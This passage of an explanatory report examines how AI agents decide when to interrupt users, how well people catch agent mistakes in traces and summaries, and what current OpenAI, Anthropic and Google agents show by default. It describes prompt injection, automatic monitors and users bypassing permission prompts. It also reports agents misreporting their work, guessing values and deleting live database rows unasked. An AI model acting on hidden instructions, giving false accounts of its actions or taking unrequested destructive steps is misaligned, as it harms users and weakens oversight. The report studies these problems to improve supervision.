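An agent can also decide whether to interrupt by how much harm an action could do. *PrivWeb*, a browser add-on, does this for personal data. A small model on the user's computer reads each page first and hides personal details from the agent. If the page contains financial information, an identity number, an online identity or an email address, PrivWeb pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. It doesn't pause for less sensitive details, such as a name or home address, but highlights them for about three seconds and lists them in a side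 panel, where the user can release them.

PrivWeb can pause the agent only for details it detects. On 100 everyday web tasks, its model found all the financial information but only about 72% of identity numbers and 71% of online identities, two of the four kinds of information that should cause a pause. Users could hide a missed detail by clicking on it, but they seldom did. Detection also took 6.4 seconds per page, which would slow down an agent that acts every nine seconds.

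Fourteen people compared PrivWeb with two reduced versions. One showed the notices but gave no control over the data, and the other had neither. Thirteen of the 14 preferred the full version. People found the notices without control more frustrating than the full version, and one participant said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." For the grocery agent, this suggests that a message such as "Paying £62.40" should come with a way to stop the payment.

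### Adapting to the user

How often an agent should interrupt also depends on the user. Amazon Science's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* (2026) introduces "responsive salience", in which an agent becomes more or less noticeable as the situation changes. In Amazon's prototype, a second agent monitors the task's complexity, its apparent risk and how comfortable the user seems. If the user is a beginner, or the work involves sensitive data, the system explains more and asks for approval more often. It may notify the user of the change, and the user can override it. When the user's confidence recovers or the task ends, the system quietly returns to its earlier settings.

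Amazon tested the idea with users but reports only quotations, not the number of participants or any measurements. Some users found the setting in which the agent communicated most tiring, while others liked the guidance. One wanted to see the agent's plan before it started but found the high setting "too annoying because I had to approve everything".

Several participants didn't notice the changes until the researchers pointed them out. Amazon Science takes this as a sign that the adjustment can feel seamless. But if the system stops asking for approval and the user doesn't notice, she may assume it would still ask before doing anything important.

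Comfort is also a poor guide to how much checking a task needs. A user may be relaxed because the agent is reliable, or because she hasn't noticed its mistakes. The participant who missed the four croissants in the study by Liang and colleagues presumably seemed comfortable. If the system asked such a user less often, she would have even fewer chances to notice the agent's mistakes.

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a paper on people and agents sharing a creative workspace, proposes letting users adjust how much of the agent's process they see. This at least leaves the decision with the user, though she may misjudge how reliable the agent is.

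### Approval out of habit

A confirmation request is useful only if the user reads it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

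The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

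These rates would raise the threshold for asking in the grocery example. If the woman caught 13.6% of mistakes instead of 70%, the threshold would rise from a 7% chance of a mistake to 37%. If she caught only 5%, it would reach 100%, so a one-minute question would not be worth asking even if the order was certain to be wrong.

She would probably do better than the testers. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a command is harder to judge than a price and an address. She would also see one or two requests per order instead of dozens. Habit may not explain all of the decline over a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who met it after 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The company also published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic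 check.

That check, called auto mode, uses a second model to review each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a 2026 study by Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Many had apparently moved from approving each action to stepping in when something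 looked wrong, although the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

Too many permission requests can also lead users to turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A designer who sets a very low threshold for asking, to be safe, may end up with users who see no requests.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent's judgement

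Designers can require confirmation for certain actions, no matter how confident the agent is. Several current products do this for payments. In their field study, Peng and colleagues instructed the agent not to complete high-risk steps by itself, such as checking out at a shop or deleting documents from cloud storage. A fixed rule makes sense for these steps because the user may be unable to undo a payment or a deletion.

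An agent following a fixed rule will sometimes ask when it would not under Horvitz's rule. If one grocery order in 100 is wrong and the woman catches 70% of the mistakes, a confirmation saves her about eight seconds per order on average. That doesn't justify a question that takes her a minute, but it almost justifies one that takes ten seconds. The saving is larger for a more expensive purchase. The main advantage of a fixed rule, though, is that it doesn't rely on the agent's estimate of *p*.

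Users can also set the level themselves. LookOut let people choose both thresholds, and one participant in the Morae study asked for something similar because they were happy to let the agent proceed but thought others might want more pauses. But few people could say whether they want a threshold of 5% or 7%, and many of the rules that Claude Code users write for what to allow are broad enough to permit almost any command. The woman with the groceries would probably find it easier to set limits that describe the result, such as "ask before you spend more than £80" or "never replace the baby formula".

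These estimates don't help when the agent hasn't detected its own mistake. If the grocery agent has registered one croissant instead of four, its estimate of *p* stays near zero and it continues to the checkout.

A separate model, such as the one used in auto mode or Sidekick's automatic pause, can catch some of these errors. But it may misread the same screen in the same way, especially if the same company made both models.

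If the agent always asks for confirmation before payment, the user can catch the error without any model detecting it, as long as the confirmation shows the supermarket's own basket and not just the agent's list of changes.

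## Do people catch an agent's mistakes by watching it or reviewing its record?

A confirmation request at checkout, a live view of the agent's clicks, or a trace opened after payment helps only if the user notices what is wrong with the order. An interface can make users feel well informed without helping them find the mistake.

A fair test needs some runs with known mistakes and some without, because a person who rejects everything would catch every mistake. It also helps to ask people how sure they are, because people with calibrated trust should feel more confident when they accept a good result than when they accept a bad one. Few studies of agents do all of this, and the most complete one had only 12 participants.

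### Seeing a mistake without noticing it

The largest study tested whether people notice when an agent is about to give away private information. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 people one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work or posting about a trip on Facebook. Each person wrote a message, then read one that an agent had written from the same made-up personal data. The agent's message always disclosed something sensitive, such as the company's confidential strategy. Participants said which message they preferred, or that both looked good. The researchers then mentioned privacy for the first time, pointed out the leaked details and asked how harmful it would be to share them.

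Only 85 people (28.3%) preferred their own message and gave privacy as a reason. Almost half (48%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. On average, people's own messages disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The messages they approved disclosed 55.0% of those details, or 38.4% if "both look good" doesn't count as approving the agent's version.

Eighty of the others, however, had no leak to catch by their own standards, because they saw no harm in any of the details even after the researchers pointed them out. Among the 216 people who saw some harm, 39% had caught the leak. Another 38 people avoided the leak by luck, because they preferred their own message for other reasons, often that the agent's didn't sound like them.

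Sixty-four participants were careful in their own messages but approved the agent's, which leaked information. More than half of them praised the agent's extra detail, which presumably included some of the leaked information. Nearly two-thirds of all participants said they would want to review an agent's message before it was sent, but they might still miss its mistakes.

These people were checking a finished message, which is closer to answering a confirmation request than to watching an agent work. They had also just written their own version and had nothing else to do. The woman with the groceries would be in the middle of a conversation, so she might notice less.

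People overlook some text almost entirely. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, had 39 people do tasks such as booking flights on altered versions of real websites. In one task, a privacy policy popped up with harmful instructions buried in it, and 38 of the 39 accepted it. They were doing the task themselves, and they had less reason to be careful because they were using an invented person's details. Some may have read the policy before accepting it, though Chen and colleagues think inattention and habit played a part.

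The result still matters for people who watch an agent. An agent may read the whole policy and follow an instruction in the ninth paragraph. The user sees the same pop-up, and the agent presses "Accept", as she probably would have done herself. She has no reason to object until the agent acts on the instruction.

### Watching an assistant shop

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to live watching. 72 people did three shopping tasks in a chat-based shop while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In some tasks, the assistant only made recommendations. In others, it acted for the shopper, for example by adding a product to the basket or applying a coupon, and the shopper could undo or edit its actions. Some participants saw only brief statements from the assistant, while others saw a preview of each action and the reason for it.

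When the assistant acted, people finished sooner, but they trusted it less, felt less in control and were more likely to override it. Previews and reasons restored some of that trust and sense of control, and also led people to look sooner at the updated basket and its controls after the assistant acted.

People with previews spent more time looking at the assistant's messages, but the previews had no reliable effect on how often they overrode the assistant. The researchers had also expected people with previews to look back and forth more between the messages and the controls, which would suggest that they were checking one against the other, but this did not happen.

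So the previews increased trust but didn't clearly increase checking. This might be harmless, because someone who understands an action may need only one look at the basket to confirm it. A shopper may also override the agent because she prefers a different product, not because she has caught a mistake, so the results don't show whether people with previews would catch more wrong items.

### Taking part in the work

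A user can also take part in the agent's work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The study compared different degrees of user involvement in planning and execution.

Involvement helped people repair poor plans and fix failed steps, but it did not help them judge when to trust the results. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, it made the plan worse.

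Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, involved people more closely by building Pista, a Microsoft Excel add-in whose agent stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each stop, the user sees an explanation, the formula, and the cells it reads and fills, and can ask a question or correct that step. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them and keeps the original version for comparison.

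Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them at the end. They found an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the other version, a difference of about six issues over 16 sessions. The count includes issues that Pista itself flagged. Their results met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the other version. Pista helped much less than Sidekick, which roughly halved the errors people left in a simpler spreadsheet.

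Pista most clearly helped people understand the agent's work. When asked what the agent had done and why, they gave more detailed explanations. They also said they trusted it more, and one participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking as a result. Checking less saves time if the agent is reliable, but it was risky in this study because about half of the requirements remained unmet.

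Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their participants described problems they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet, but the small differences in issues found and requirements met only weakly support such a general conclusion. Stopping at every decision would also bring back the interruptions that background execution is meant to avoid.

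### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Many people would rather leave the agent alone and check its work later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had used AI agents before, so they probably knew more about agents' mistakes than most users.

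The first study used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising an agent that works in a browser. Its trace lists the plan and every action, with a summary of each group of actions. The user can watch the browser live or look through screenshots beside the text, and a summary of the answer appears at the end.

Each participant started three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a basket, saving a list of tuna appetizers from a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Although participants could correct the agent or try again, the pizza order ended up wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

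The wrong pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's account. The participant believed the log, according to which the agent had added three items, but the restaurant's basket contained only two.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The agent also tended to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

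Nine of the 12 participants found parts of the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to understand. Several looked beyond the final answer only if something in it seemed wrong. But a guessed ticket price can look as plausible as a real one, so they had no reason to look further.

Other participants noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of six recipes and called this "probably good enough". A person can reasonably decide that a complete list isn't worth another attempt, so that participant had not failed to supervise the agent.

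### Three shorter records

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter summaries of the trace. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was right. With each summary, they judged two wrong answers and one right answer. They could reply that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks. Each summary linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

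| Summary | What it might show for the grocery order | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart: the main actions in order | "Find last order", "Fill basket", "Choose slot", "Pay" | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Citation: a short explanation with links to the evidence | "Reordered 24 items, with one substitution", with a link to the basket | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
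| Specification: a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | "All 24 items ordered", with a tick; "Assumed that another brand of oat milk is acceptable" | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

People did best with the specification, but each summary came with different tasks, so its tasks may have been easier. They also took longest with it, spending almost nine minutes on each task, compared with six and a half with either of the other summaries. These times include thinking aloud and writing down their reasons.

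On average, people also liked the specification best. But when eight of them ranked the designs by how well each supported checking, the full trace came first because of its detail. Summaries are quicker to scan, but someone who suspects a mistake still needs to see exactly what the agent did.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots, and follow a link to the original website to check the source.

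Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. They said whether each answer was right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which compares the gap between two averages with how much individual results vary:

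*g* = (average with the new interface − average with the standard trace) ÷ standard deviation × a correction for small samples

For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface, a difference of −41 seconds. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is about −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The minus sign means that the time fell, so −0.65 is a medium-sized reduction.

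Some counts in the table are calculated from the published averages and percentages. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain each estimate is.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | – |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
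| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the standard trace. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard trace. The new interface may have helped people find mistakes sooner, but the interval for this effect includes zero, so this could be due to chance.

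The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the standard trace, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. Calibrated trust should work this way, and the doubt might prompt a user to check again. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases. They wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each interface, so this needs a larger study. But if the pattern holds, the redesign removed a useful doubt.

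The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface still showed a tick. One participant doubted the ticks because they made the agent look "100% confident".

The study may also understate the benefits of the new interface. Because participants could use a browser, many did the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the two displays. People are less likely to redo the task in everyday use, and several participants said they would want a quicker way to check. Judging one answer took nearly four minutes with either interface. If the woman spent that long checking a six-minute grocery order, she would lose much of the time the agent had saved her.

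She might also catch fewer mistakes than the 70% assumed in the earlier calculation of when to ask. These participants noticed 54%, even though they knew their job was to judge the answer.

### Why a sensible process misleads

When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, their most common justification was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 participants gave this kind of reason, including one who wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did."

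A step can look right in a summary even if the agent carried it out badly. "Look up the price of a child's ticket" is a sensible step whether the agent finds the price or guesses it. In the grocery order, "Add croissants" could describe adding one croissant or four. A user who compares the steps with what she would have done is checking the plan, so she can miss a mistake in how the agent carried it out. This may be why people did worst with the flowchart, which showed little except the process.

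The Pista study points to the same danger. One participant let the agent continue "because it matched with what I wanted to do". Sabouri and colleagues see this match as an advantage, because a user who expects certain steps can more easily spot one that doesn't fit. That is true when the agent takes an unexpected step, but if it takes the expected step and carries it out incorrectly, the familiar step may reassure the user.

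Evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Some participants in the second study accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting screenshots, but they hadn't always looked at all of them. In the third study, people often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

People also used the process to find errors, so hiding it isn't a good solution either. Some felt lost with the specification, which showed requirements without the sequence of actions. People went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations.

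A better trace would also show what the agent didn't do. Participants wanted to know which sources it had not looked at, what it had failed to find and where it could have chosen differently. They particularly liked the list of assumptions, which two of them used to find errors. For the groceries, such a trace might list the assumption that the saved address was current.

The ticks should also depend on something other than the agent's own report, such as the supermarket's order confirmation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest using automatic judges to track requirements but did not test this.

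### Comparing sources

People can find out what an agent did faster when its trace is well organised. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows the same run at several levels of detail, including an activity feed and a timeline of how long each step took. Eight people answered questions about past runs, such as which files the agents had produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

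The participants knew what to look for, and they knew from the quiz where to find it. A user checking a grocery order doesn't have that guidance. If she already suspects that the address is wrong, a searchable trace will help her confirm it quickly, but it won't lead her to suspect the error.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested Trace2Flow, a display that makes some mistakes easier to notice. It uses a model to turn the record of a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, and the lines show how data passed between them. The user can open a box to see its input and output, and can rerun that step.

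Twenty regular users of AI agents watched replays of runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In every session they saw the request, a list of the agent's progress and the final output, and in half of the sessions they also saw the graph. In some runs the agent had made a mistake, and in others the request was faulty.

| What had gone wrong | Noticed without the graph | Noticed with the graph |
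|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Relevant and irrelevant news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books were missing from a third spreadsheet page | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews again, along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

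The graph helped most with mistakes that changed its shape. One participant noticed that it had branches for two spreadsheet pages when there should have been three. The fictional place didn't change the shape, so the graph made little difference. An old delivery address would be similar, because the graph would look the same whichever address the agent used.

These results don't contradict how poorly the flowchart performed, because Wu and colleagues compared their graph with having no such record, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries. Trace2Flow also let people inspect the data at each step, so they could check the execution as well as the plan.

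But the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because every run in the study contained a mistake, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The graph may have helped people find mistakes, or it may partly have made them more suspicious. A study that included successful runs could separate these effects.

Comparing sources also seems to help people notice mistakes. They noticed the mistake in one of the ten sessions where they looked only at the output. One participant had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the final spreadsheet, and assumed that everything had worked. People noticed the mistake in four of the eight sessions where they looked at both the output and the graph but didn't compare them. When they compared sources, for example by reading the request alongside the output, they noticed it in 17 of 23 sessions (74%). Careful people may be more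 likely to make such comparisons, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the better results.

An interface could make the comparison for the user. For the groceries, it could show last week's order next to the supermarket's confirmation and highlight the differences, such as the new oat milk and the three extra croissants. This wouldn't reveal an address that was already out of date last week, so the interface would have to check the address against the woman's current one.

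### When the record isn't enough

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that a model's stated reasons may not reflect what drove its action, so a trace is a poor guide to why an agent acted. When an agent buys something, for example, the order confirmation is better evidence of what it bought than the agent's explanation is of why.

Late review can also make a mistake harder to fix. If the agent selects an old address at the start of the order, it may then compare the wrong delivery slots. Correcting the address at the end could mean choosing a slot again, and perhaps replacing items that the branch serving the correct address doesn't stock. Pista's method of returning to one step and redoing only what depends on it would help, as long as the shop still allows changes.

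Some actions can't be undone. If an agent posts details of a patient's recovery on Facebook, the therapist can delete the post but can't make people forget it. A perfect trace would show which step went wrong and might help prevent the same mistake next time, but it would come too late to protect the patient's privacy.

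## What do the agents people use today show by default?

Companies had to choose their agents' default settings before most of this research existed. In 2025, OpenAI made people watch its agent on sensitive websites. By late 2026, the main agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly let users do something else while the agents worked. The companies now rely more on automatic checks and a few confirmation requests.

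### From watch mode to the cloud

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that worked in its own browser on a remote computer. When a site needed a password or payment details, Operator asked the user to take over and took no screenshots while she typed. It was meant to ask for approval before significant steps, such as submitting an order. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, "watch mode" required her to supervise it closely.

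OpenAI kept watch mode when it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode turned on in sensitive contexts, such as when the agent was logged in to an email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation, for example to check messages.

Watch mode was partly a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model resisted hidden instructions to fetch and leak private data 67% of the time, without the filters and monitors that OpenAI had added to the product. In October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, seemed to rely on the user watching the agent carefully "at all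 times" as its main defence. OpenAI's head of security published an account of its other defences the next day.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. For long web tasks, ChatGPT now has a "cloud browser", which also runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, says it can carry on after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone. Since August, it has been able to do this on sites that require a login, which OpenAI's documentation had ruled out shortly before, according to Notebookcheck. The help page still says that it will ask for confirmation, but doesn't mention watch mode, which in 2025 stopped ChatGPT agent if the user looked away while it was logged in to her email.

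### Seven current agents and one from 2025

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Microsoft, Apple or Chinese phone makers. Most of it comes from the companies' help pages, including Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* and *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. These pages describe what a product is designed to do, which may differ from what it does. The description of Chrome's display comes from 9to5Google (2026).

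| Agent and date of description | Where it runs | What is visible | When it stops to ask | How the user takes over | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025, since withdrawn) | A browser on a remote computer | The agent's work, which the user has to watch on sensitive sites | Logins; before purchases, emails and similar steps | "Take over browser" in a menu | Chats, browsing history and screenshots, until the user deletes them |
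| ChatGPT's cloud browser (November 2026) | A browser on a remote computer | Progress in the conversation | New websites; logins; payments, bookings and other steps that are hard to reverse | Asks ChatGPT for a link to the browser | The conversation |
| Codex on a Mac (May 2026) | The user's own apps, in the background | App windows behind the user's own; a notice if the Mac is locked | New apps; sometimes before sensitive or disruptive steps | Stops the task or uses the computer herself | The conversation; some file changes, once saved |
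| Claude in Chrome (November 2026) | The user's own browser | A coloured group of tabs; a side panel | When an automatic check flags an action; before entering sensitive information | Stops the task and uses the tab herself | The conversation; a history of permissions |
| Claude's built-in browser (November 2026) | A separate browser inside the Claude app | The web page, beside the conversation | The first action on each site; when a check flags an action | Stops the task | The conversation, with links to pages |
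| Claude on a Mac (November 2026) | The user's own apps, in the background | App windows behind the user's own | New apps; before first taking the full screen | Stops Claude | The conversation |
| Gemini in Chrome (January to August 2026) | A new tab in the user's own browser | A glowing tab with a badge; a list of steps in a side panel | Before buying, posting or using saved passwords | "Take over task", then "Give back task" | Possibly page content, in the user's Gemini activity |
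| Gemini on Android (June to November 2026) | A virtual display on the phone | A permanent notification; a live view on request | The first use of an app; before sending messages or changing an address; at logins and payments | "Take control" | The chat |

### More work in the background

Gemini's phone automation has worked in the background since its launch in March 2026, and the other companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI gave Codex background control of Mac apps in April. Claude now works in background windows by default on macOS 15 and later, and takes over the screen only if the user chooses "Full control" in the settings. In August, Anthropic also gave Claude its own browser, which is now the default for people who don't already use Claude in Chrome.

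In May, OpenAI added an option, which the user has to turn on, that lets Codex work on a locked Mac. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that the locked screen shows the notice "Codex is Using Your Mac". Codex covers every display while it works, which stops passers-by from reading the user's documents but also stops the user from watching. If she touches the keyboard or pointer, the Mac locks again and Codex can't unlock it until she has unlocked it herself, so she can't look at the work from her desk without interrupting it.

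Codex on Windows still takes over the screen. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, says this happens because Codex relies on what is visible on the display. He describes remote control as the intended way to use it, with the user following the task from a phone or another computer.

Much of the agents' work no longer involves a screen. Anthropic has Claude try a direct connection to a service first, then a browser, and only then the apps on the computer. Gemini also uses a direct connection to an app when one is available, and Google doesn't offer screen automation for those apps. Direct connections are usually faster, but if the woman's supermarket had one, she couldn't follow her order in Gemini's live view.

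Users can still watch the agent work in some apps. In the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Claude's built-in browser opens beside the conversation, so the user can follow it or ignore it without switching windows.

### Fewer questions

Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser and asks her very little by default. It starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude checks each action for dangers such as prompt injection and leaks of private data. It blocks any action it considers unsafe, then looks for another route or asks the user. If its actions keep being blocked, it switches to asking about each step. The user can also choose to approve each action herself, or to turn off both the questions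 and the automatic check.

This check may not catch an ordinary shopping mistake, such as the wrong brand of oat milk, because it isn't a security threat. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* adds that a separate check compares consequential actions, such as submitting a form, with the original request. That check might catch an order for four croissants if the request specified one, but a substitute for a sold-out product is harder to classify as a mismatch.

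The new side panel also no longer starts by showing a plan to users who choose to approve Claude's work manually. The plan listed the websites and the approach. Now Claude may ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action. In Claude Code, users reject plans far more often than individual requests, so showing a plan may be a better way to involve them. Nobody has published the same comparison for Claude in Chrome.

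Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether Claude can make purchases. The August version of the permissions guide lists them among the actions Claude may not take under any setting, while the announcement from the same month describes them as actions Claude asks about first. The user would decide whether to pay under either rule, but under the first she would also have to make the payment herself.

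OpenAI separates permission to visit a website from approval of an action. By default, the cloud browser asks before it visits a new site. The user can relax this setting, and the browser will still ask before a payment. OpenAI has published test results only for its older agents. One of these, ChatGPT agent, asked before 91% of the actions that required confirmation and before all the financial transactions in the test. OpenAI considers 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

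### The grocery order in practice

On Android, a small notification at the top of the screen would show the woman that Gemini was working. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says she can't dismiss it, "so it's always clear when it's running". This guards against an agent running without her knowledge, but the notification would look the same if Gemini had chosen the wrong milk. To change the milk, she would tap "View progress" and then "Take control".

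Google's list of reasons to ask includes changing a delivery address but not substituting items. Asking about an address change protects the shopper from malicious messages meant to redirect the order. Using an old address that the supermarket has saved involves no change, so it wouldn't trigger this question.

She would be more likely to notice the address at the checkout. Gemini may hand control to her for the final step, with the supermarket's own page on screen. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat, so she might have to open the browser to see that page.

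Taking over can also interrupt the agent's work. OpenAI warned that *ChatGPT agent* might have to restart its run, or ask again, after the user returned control. The newer cloud browser has a secure form for passwords, so the user can sign in without taking over the whole browser. The model can't see what she types there.

### What the user can check afterwards

The conversation is the main record in most of these products. Claude's Chrome sessions stay in the user's account, and the user can reopen them on another device. Codex can list file changes, but those made through a desktop app may not appear until the app has saved them and the project tracks the file.

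Google has promised a list of the AI assistants that were active on a phone in the past 24 hours and the apps they used. The woman could see from this list that Gemini had opened the supermarket's app, but not what it had put in the basket. *Gemini Live is testing a new Activity tab* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports unfinished code for a page that would show one-off and scheduled tasks together. Google may never release this page.

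Keeping a fuller record reduces the user's privacy. ChatGPT agent kept its screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and they could show anything on the pages it had visited. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the company can keep a copy of the latest screenshot as part of its record of an automatic check. It advises users not to open the side panel on pages they don't want stored. TechSpot reports that with Gemini in Chrome, Google may temporarily log page content to the user's account, depending on their privacy settings.

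Saved logins also outlast the task, and companies' descriptions of them aren't always consistent. According to the November help page, when a user copies her logins into Claude's built-in browser, every site on the list starts out selected, with banks and email labelled and placed first. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, from August, describes the opposite default, with banks and email left out unless the user includes them. A user who trusted the August description could give later tasks access to her bank by accepting the list unchanged.

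### The companies' reasons and data

Anthropic and Google present background work as a convenience. Anthropic describes its separate browser as a way to "hand off the web part of the task and stay where you are". It also argues that automatic approval reduces interruptions while keeping oversight. Google says people can keep using their phones while the agent works.

Both also hold the user responsible for what the agent does. Google's help page lists unexpected purchases among these actions, and Anthropic's lists messages, purchases and changes to data. A user who accepts the offer to do something else is therefore still responsible for actions she didn't see.

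Of the three, only Anthropic appears to have published user data in support of a new default. Besides publishing the figures on how readily people approve requests, it compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade each one for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks.

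The difference may not be due to the checks, because users chose their own mode and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. Anthropic announced in October that automatic checks would become the default in most of its apps, but noted that the data came only from Claude Code. Harmful commands from a coding agent are quite different from a shopping agent's mistakes, such as buying the wrong milk.

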